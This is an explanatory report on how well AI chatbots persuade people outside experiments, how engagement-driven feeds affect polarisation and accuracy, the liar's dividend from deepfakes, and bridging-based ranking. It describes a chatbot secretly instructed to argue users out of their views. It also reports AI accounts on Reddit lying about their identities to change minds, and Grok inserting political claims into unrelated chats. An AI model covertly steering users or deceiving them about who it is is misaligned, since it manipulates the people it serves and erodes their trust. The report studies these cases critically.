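In paid experiments, AI models now change more minds than expert human persuaders, but outside experiments people can ignore them. The best field evidence so far comes from an eight-week study in 2026, in which a chatbot that covertly argued with users shifted their views about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. Election campaigns and influence operations that used AI have also shown little sign of success, but their results are much harder to interpret.

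### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Most persuasion experiments measure the effect on people who have already agreed to pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, split persuasion into two steps, because voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. With a few more steps, the chain looks like this:

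average shift = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts − effect of opposing persuasion

Blogger Karthik Tadepalli reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that one campaign's chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted. Suppose each person who replied became 21 percentage points more likely to support the campaign's side, which was the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week study. If the campaign texted 10,000 voters, 170 would reply and it would gain about 36 supporters, an average shift of about 0.36 percentage points among everyone texted.

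Some of those 36 would later change back. If the effect faded as it did in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, about 12 would remain after about a month. If it faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about five would remain after five to ten months. A rival campaign with an equally good chatbot could cancel out even those.

The 21-point estimate is also optimistic, because it comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss a policy on which few Americans have firm views. And since 1.7% of people replied, the average could not move by more than 1.7 points even if the chatbot won over all of them.

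The cost of getting people to listen also offsets most of what AI saves. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, at $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning. AI therefore cuts the cost per persuaded voter by only a quarter to a half, although it makes the conversations themselves far cheaper.

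### A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

Kalla ran the eight-week study with Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment started, so they would know and trust it. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences.

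The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers chose it because opinions on it should be easy to move, and because a chatbot can bring it up naturally when people ask about work or money. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The control group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The covert group got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of UBI whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation.
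- The open group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week. To keep the covert arguments discreet, they used a second AI model to check whether each mention of UBI sounded natural. If a reply ended with a forced mention, the software deleted its last paragraph before the user saw it.

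At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI on five-point scales. These are the shifts towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

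The last row treats the question about a UBI of $1,500 a month as a ballot measure and counts neutral answers as votes against. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero in the first row and indistinguishable from zero in the last. Kalla and colleagues compare it to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably voters see a candidate.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

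The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never received the treatment because they never saw UBI mentioned. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered UBI, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

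But the shortage of openings explains less of the result than it seems to. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached, assuming that the instructions made no difference to anyone else:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If the chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would have about doubled, but it would still have been only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

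The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were persuasive when they argued openly. In a separate experiment with crowd workers, they shifted views on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation. They could make only a much weaker case covertly, with about 54 words on UBI in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If a model persuades by making many claims, it has little chance to do so in a passing remark during a chat about household budgets.

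Part of the gap also comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right afterwards, when it was strongest, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, or about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is less reliable because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about. The open conversation's lead might have shrunk a good deal if the researchers had surveyed everyone again months later. Covert arguments can continue for as long as people use the chatbot, but weekly surveys showed no sign that their effect was building up.

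The covert group was also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were 0.11 to 0.13 SD on each question. Both groups used the chatbot about equally, but the researchers were paying the participants to use it, so this is weak evidence that real customers would stay.

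The study tests whether a company could move opinion by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. It does not test a model that a company has trained to persuade, which could be more effective, or a chatbot that draws on slanted sources. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive content, which may have put them on guard. But Kalla and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues or in a prominent election.

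### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The American midterms of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted $19.7 million of this spending by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*) and $137 million by mid-October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*). The final figure was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That multiple implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000.

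The true sum spent on these advertisements is larger. The Wesleyan Media Project finds them by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes, and calls its early total "surely an undercount". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost badly. Tadepalli adds that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had been changing minds, the argument goes, Republicans should have done better than their polls. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won the Texas Senate race for the Democrats (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

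However, election results are a weak test of this. Spending on all advertisements passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI advertisements accounted for less than 3% of it. If $7 billion of ordinary advertising for one side would move the vote by 2 points, and AI-made advertisements do twice as much per dollar, the AI advertisements would have moved the vote by about 0.1 points, which is too small to detect when the polling error is four points. The results do rule out a very large effect, such as a late swing of several points towards the side that used more AI.

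Some of these advertisements may not have been meant for undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that campaigns make them to go viral among influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers. The experiments with chatbots tested conversations, so they provide little evidence about the effects of AI-made advertisements.

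Campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that hold thousands of text conversations a day using campaign-approved material and sometimes try to change voters' minds. One customer was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

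Few voters have replied to campaign texts sent by AI. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group called Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that its virtual assistant had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. The companies behind another system reported a 2% response to nearly 71,000 texts, according to CMOtech. They also advertised their peak rate of 4.77% as nearly five times the industry standard, which implies that about 1% of people reply to ordinary campaign texts. On average, AI texting has apparently not done much better than that.

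In the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, Tadepalli reports that 10–20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 voters targeted. They may be worth reaching, since their conversations could be longer than those in the experiments, but someone could also send only a few texts over an hour.

Reply rates don't show how many people changed their minds, or how many already supported the candidate. A campaign could find out by not texting a random tenth of its list and surveying both groups afterwards. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that the chatbots also record what each voter wants, and that campaigns use this to shape later messages.

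### How far influence operations have spread

Governments and private groups also run influence operations, organised and usually covert campaigns to shift opinion, often through false accounts. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used ChatGPT. It rated the reach of the early ones on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
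|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Into mainstream news media |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat its claims |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

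These ratings show that AI did not give those operations an audience. They are weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because they date from 2024 and the operations that investigators catch may be the clumsier ones. OpenAI also cannot see operations that run open-weight models on their own computers. The scale measures how far content spreads, so a small operation that deeply convinced one community would still score low.

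*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

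This is the strongest evidence of AI persuasion among people who hadn't agreed to an experiment. But these people had asked strangers to argue with them, which hardly anyone does in an ordinary feed.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli accepts that something like this has happened in experiments, but argues that it has made little difference elsewhere because AI "can't make you listen", even if it can win an argument. Study participants volunteer for a long conversation and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source, while a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Simon also calls persuasiveness the easy part, and thinks the difficulty of getting attention will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.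 *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) criticizes most of the research for forcing people to see the message and for not measuring whether they consider this kind of outreach legitimate.

The evidence supports this view for anyone who starts without an audience, such as a campaign with a list of phone numbers or a network of new accounts. The companies that run popular chatbots and social media feeds differ because they already have one.

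It is uncertain how much people use chatbots for politics. Kalla and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would bring up elections about once every 20 weeks. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report a higher share, with political questions making up between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. The share depends heavily on what counts as political, and including policy and social issues raises the Claude figure to 5.75%. Bode and Groome also cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

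That 8% is nearly five times the share of voters who answered the campaign's texts. If a slanted chatbot moved each person in that 8% by only 5 points, the average shift across all adults would be 0.4 points, slightly more than in the texting example. The calculation assumes that they all used the same chatbot or that every company slanted its answers the same way. It also ignores that most people ask for plain facts, such as the date of the election, which leave a chatbot little room to argue.

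A company's chatbot would also face less opposing persuasion. Television advertisements run alongside the other side's advertisements, but the other side isn't present in a private chat. In the eight-week study, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so supporters and opponents of UBI moved in opposite directions and the overall balance of opinion would have changed little. A company that wanted a particular outcome would push everyone toward it. Among a billion users, a shift of one percentage point is 10 million people. Kalla and colleagues acknowledge that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election, and campaigns spend billions on advertisements whose effects are no larger.

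The main obstacle for such a company is that people may notice. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the news media quickly reported it. A subtler slant would be less likely to be noticed but, judging by the eight-week study, much less persuasive.

Outsiders can also reach a chatbot's users by influencing its answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns on how to do this, for example by setting out a candidate's positions more clearly on their website. The study found that chatbots often cited YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can reach people when they ask about the candidate, without needing them to answer a text.

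All of this evidence is about AI from 2026 or earlier. Linch put current AI persuasion between the median human and the median professional, giving more weight to its small visible impact on the world than to the experiments. The estimate covers building relationships, starting movements and capturing attention as well as debating. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), Linch adds that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other office jobs, whereas software engineers adopted them very quickly. That would be odd if the models were already better than most professionals at the whole job.

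Linch nevertheless expects that AI could soon go well beyond the best human persuaders, and thinks the danger is greatest in skills that the experiments don't measure. An AI system might persuade people by changing what they believe everyone else thinks, or by gaining their trust over months. Better arguments wouldn't raise the texting campaign's 1.7-point ceiling, but getting more people to reply would. Linch offers little direct evidence that superhuman persuasion is close, and now considers it somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. Reply rates at the next few elections would be an early sign, especially if campaigns randomly assigned voters to receive texts from either an AI system or a human volunteer.

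## What engagement-driven feeds and synthetic content do to public reasoning

An AI system could damage public reasoning without winning a single vote. Most of the effects on public reasoning that researchers have measured outside the laboratory come from feeds, not generative AI. Hostile posts make people feel slightly colder towards their political opponents, and X's algorithm has shifted some users' opinions. The main worry about synthetic content is that it gives people a reason to doubt things that are real.

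### Switching Facebook's algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that the chronological feed did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

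The feeds themselves changed a great deal. This table uses the researchers' figures for Facebook from their press release, published in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*:

| Share of the feed | Algorithmic | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |

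The chronological feed had less abuse, but more politics and more unreliable sources. If abuse and unreliable sources both make people more hostile, those two changes may have partly cancelled each other out.

Two related experiments changed other features of the Facebook feed. One removed reshared posts, and the other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which made up about half of what the median user saw. Neither had a measurable effect on polarisation.

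Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, went further than the results when he said the studies showed "little evidence" that social media causes harmful polarisation. The estimates of affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other, had a margin of error of about 0.03 SD. In the United States this gap grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or just under 0.03 SD a year, so the experiments could have missed an effect as large as an average year's growth.

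Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed around the election. The comparison group therefore probably saw a milder version of the algorithm than usual, which would make the algorithm's effect look smaller. As in the audit of Twitter, the chronological feed also still contained any angrier posts that people had learned to write because of ranking.

### Switching X's algorithm on

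Most participants in the Meta experiment had used an algorithmic feed for years before the researchers took it away. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

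The table shows how people who switched differed from people who stayed on their old feed, in percentage points:

| | Switched the algorithm on | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
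| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the "on" column are statistically significant, though the estimates are imprecise. The 4.7-point shift, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7. None of the differences in the "off" column is significant. That comparison included three times as many people, so the experiment would probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

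Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the algorithm showing some people posts by conservative activists, whom they then followed and kept following. Posts by conservative accounts made up a share 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, an increase of 60%. The same thing may have happened on Facebook.

New follows are probably not the whole explanation, since only about 4 more people in every 100 followed a conservative account. Differences between the two groups of users may also contribute. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. Reweighting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new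 one.

The algorithm did not change affective polarisation or which party people identified with. The changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

Whether a shift to the right damages public reasoning depends on whether people had good reasons for it, as it would for a shift to the left. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. People may therefore have changed their views based on less reporting and more campaigning, though the experiment didn't test what they knew.

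### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the number of hostile political posts in an experiment with 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which describes the experiment, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

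Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days with an unchanged feed, participants entered the main phase, which lasted a week:

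- In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of participants. They saw 91% fewer of them than the control group.
- In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Participants saw 23% more hostile posts than their control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each result is barely statistically significant, but the two experiments had separate control groups and moved people in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

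Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to three years or more of growth in American polarisation. The comparison makes the effects sound more lasting than the evidence shows, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Participants reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey.

The amount of hostility removed may explain why this study found an effect when the Facebook one did not. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw on X, so moving them down the feed removed nearly 10 posts in every 100. Facebook's chronological feed removed between one and two uncivil posts in every 100. The studies define hostility differently, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who saw little politics, but the difference is large. Changing the ranking method may do little to reduce polarisation unless it also removes most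 of the hostile posts.

### Which feeds make beliefs more accurate

Removing unreliable content does not necessarily leave people better informed. When Meta's academic partners removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, participants saw 31% less content from untrustworthy sources. But they also saw less than half as much political news, and their knowledge of the news fell.

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested more directly how ranking affects accuracy. The experiment, published in full in 2026, began with 497 Americans voting up, voting down or passing on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

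Another 995 people rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five ways of choosing the posts:

- Random ranking picked any three posts.
- Plain engagement ranking picked the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- Personalised engagement ranking picked the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side. It is the closest of the five to a commercial feed.
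- Bridging-based ranking, which favours content approved by people who usually disagree, picked the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- Accuracy-seeking ranking, which the paper calls "intelligence-based", picked posts that the other side liked and the reader's own side tended to pass over. The aim was to show people inconvenient facts.

The researchers measured accuracy by squared error:

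change in a group's error = (T − average belief after)² − (T − average belief before)²

T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. July 2023 was the hottest on record, so T is 100. If a group's average belief rose from 60 to 65, its error fell from 1,600 to 1,225. The researchers also calculated each individual's error the same way and measured consensus by how much the spread of beliefs shrank.

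They then drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group from one condition improved more than a group from another. 50% means neither condition did better.

| Compared with | Bridging did better on consensus | Accuracy-seeking did better on group accuracy | Accuracy-seeking did better on individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
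| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Accuracy-seeking | 33% | – | – |

Personalised engagement ranking had the worst overall results on both consensus and accuracy, but people found its posts the most insightful and upvoted them the most. This resembles the problem with chatbots that learn from users' ratings, since people's approval was a poor measure of how well the posts informed them.

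The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that an accuracy-seeking method beat engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures it beat only the personalised version. Readers found the posts from plain engagement ranking the least civil and the most emotional, yet it clearly beat the accuracy-seeking method. The results suggest that a feed harms accuracy more by showing each side its own favourite posts than by showing everyone posts that provoke a reaction.

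However, the accuracy results depend on only three predictions. A ranking method that pushed beliefs in random directions would have a one-in-eight chance of pushing all three the right way. Drawing 10,000 groups does not fix this, because they all come from the same few hundred people answering the same questions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) notes that the effects varied by topic and that neither alternative was best in every case. Repeating the experiment with a hundred predictions would give a much better idea of which ranking method makes people more accurate.

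### Whether feeds make citizens stop trusting each other

Benton (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment*, argues that engagement ranking threatens something more basic than accurate beliefs. The argument builds on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that a free society will always contain people with conflicting ideas of a good life. Such a society is stable only if citizens are willing to treat each other fairly despite these disagreements. The argument has five steps:

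1. People keep to fair terms with those they disagree with only if they trust them to do the same. Rawls calls this reciprocity.
2. This trust grows as people see others doing their part.
3. Feeds that rank by engagement amplify hateful, extremist and false posts, because people react to them.
4. Citizens therefore see many others who seem to reject their freedom or equality, and they respond with fear, distrust and resentment.
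5. They stop reciprocating. They may still obey the rules, but only until their own side is strong enough to change them.

Benton blames algorithms for only part of this. American institutions gave black citizens good reason for resentment long before social media, and some white Christians resented losing their privileged position. Benton also accepts that people can have good reasons to distrust groups that threaten them.

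The last three steps are partly empirical, and Benton says they need more research. The evidence is strongest for step 3. An audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm amplified hostile posts. This is better support than the figure Benton uses, that content that evokes anger has a 34% higher engagement rate. That figure comes from a study of *New York Times* articles, in which an article one standard deviation angrier than average had 34% higher odds of making the newspaper's most-emailed list. The study did not look at feeds, and awe raised the odds by nearly as much (30%).

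Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on steps 3 and 4. William Brady and colleagues built feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create them, and randomly assigned 2,000 users to these feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it.

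People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Both results support Benton's argument, particularly the second, because it shows that these users misjudged how much abuse others tolerate. If the feed had simply revealed how hostile people are, losing trust in them would be reasonable, and Rawls's theory would give no grounds for blaming the feed.

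The evidence on whether people become more hostile is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found a small drop in warmth towards the other party, while the experiments on Facebook and on X's own algorithm found no change in affective polarisation. The Bluesky users did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared, which suggests that people do not learn to express outrage within two months just by seeing more of it.

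None of these studies tested step 5. Someone can feel cold towards the other party and still accept an election result or serve on a jury with its supporters. Researchers could test reciprocity by adding a game to an experiment like Piccardi's. Each participant would decide how much money to entrust to a stranger from the other party, who could return a fair share or keep it all. If participants whose feeds were more hostile entrusted less, Benton's argument would have much better support.

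### The liar's dividend

These feed experiments did not vary how much of the content was AI-generated, so they can't show what synthetic content does to public reasoning. Synthetic content could lead people to believe fakes. It could also create a "liar's dividend", the benefit a dishonest person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a politician has taken a bribe, and cameras catch one bribe in five. If fake bribery videos exist of one politician in 1,000, whether guilty or innocent, then a politician who appears in a bribery video is more than 99% likely to be guilty. If fake videos exist of one politician in 20, the figure drops to 83%. People therefore have good reason to trust video less as fakes become more common, but this also makes it easier for guilty politicians to escape blame.

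Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether a politician benefits from saying that a story is fake. They considered whether this might help by making voters unsure what to believe or by rallying supporters against the politician's opponents.

Politicians who called a true scandal fake kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, and the tactic worked on voters from different parties. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, notes that the tactic was less successful when there was video of the wrongdoing, which is the kind of evidence that deepfakes are supposed to discredit. But these experiments predate today's video generators, and people may now find it easier to believe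 that a video is fake.

The results show that dismissing a real story as fake can work, but they don't show that AI has made this more effective. Politicians could call a newspaper story fake long before generative AI existed. To measure what AI adds, researchers have to vary whether people encounter fakes, or are told about them, and then test whether they still believe real content.

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos without helping them spot fake ones. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed British participants either a deceptive deepfake of Barack Obama or a version that revealed the trick. The deceptive clips left more people uncertain than deceived. Uncertain participants also had less trust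 in news on social media, but this is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the deepfake itself reduced trust.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines as false.

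These studies suggest that awareness of AI fakes can reduce belief in true information as well as false. They do not show how much trust has fallen in everyday life. People in experiments get a warning or label just before they judge a video or headline, but elsewhere they usually see neither and can check who published the item. A better test would give people a feed with more or fewer synthetic posts for several weeks, then ask them to judge real and fake news from outside the feed. An extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues built could do this if it could reliably detect AI-generated posts.

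### AI that helps people reason together

AI can also improve public reasoning. The calmer feeds on X required a language model to judge thousands of posts in real time. Its judgements agreed with those of trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. AI models have also talked people out of conspiracy theories, though they are about as good at talking people into them.

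Other researchers have used AI to help groups find agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system chooses the draft with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

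In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They found the system's statements clearer and less biased. The groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's objections instead of simply restating the majority's view.

The members wrote to the system and not to each other, so it helped them agree without the direct exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind. Burton and colleagues also point out that consensus is a poor goal for a question with a factual answer, such as how far the sea will rise, because everyone may agree on the wrong figure. On such questions, a group can do better if its members keep disagreeing and their errors cancel out.

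The Habermas Machine chooses statements by predicted approval, much as a feed ranks posts by predicted reactions and a chatbot learns from users' ratings. But a personalised feed can succeed by pleasing each side separately, while the Habermas Machine needs a statement that people on both sides will accept. They might still accept one that is too vague to decide anything. Researchers could check for this by asking members of each group separately what the statement they endorsed would require in a specific case.

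## Ways to change the incentives

The Habermas Machine succeeds only if people on both sides accept its statements, and a social media company can use a similar test to choose posts. In a six-month experiment with 9,386 Americans, feeds with more constructive content slightly reduced hostility between the parties. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. AI companies have written rules against manipulation by their chatbots, though outsiders can check only some of them. In Europe, legal action against addictive design still consists mostly of proposals and preliminary findings.

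### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls the most common version "diverse approval". It starts from a simple quantity:

a(s, G) = share of people in group G who agree with statement s

The platform then has to combine the groups' figures, and one simple way is to score each post by its lowest. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 45% of each party approve of another. If the parties are equally large, the partisan post has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%. But its lowest figure is 10%, so bridging-based ranking puts the other post first. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn use a similar example in *Bridging Systems* (2023), and caution that real systems of either kind can be far more sophisticated.

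This method needs to know who belongs to which group. X's Community Notes, launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, works without that information. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula for predicting how a user u will rate a note n:

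predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is higher for users who rate generously. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note. Software chooses all the values to fit users' actual ratings, without anyone labeling users as liberal or conservative. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the system learns whichever viewpoints best explain how people rate notes, and anyone can reproduce its decisions from public code and data.

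Suppose μ is 0.2, every iᵤ is 0, and users' viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A slanted note with iₙ = 0.25 and fₙ = 0.4 gets predicted ratings of 0.85 from the +1 side and 0.05 from the −1 side. A more neutral note with iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0.05 gets 0.70 and 0.60. If nine in ten raters are on the +1 side, the slanted note has the higher average, 0.77 against 0.69. The formula still scores the neutral note higher, so a large group can't get a note published just by outnumbering its opponents.

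However, a correct note will stay hidden if one side refuses to call it helpful, and X may publish a wrong one that both sides like.

Companies have also used bridging to rank content. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that Meta began favouring comments with "diverse engagement" in 2021, after internal experiments found that this reduced polarising content and views of bullying comments. Google's Jigsaw unit instead scores the text itself for qualities such as curiosity, nuance and personal stories. This works before anyone has reacted to a post, but somebody has to decide which qualities count.

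### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, three of them chosen through a competition. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group with ordinary feeds.

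| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | No significant change |
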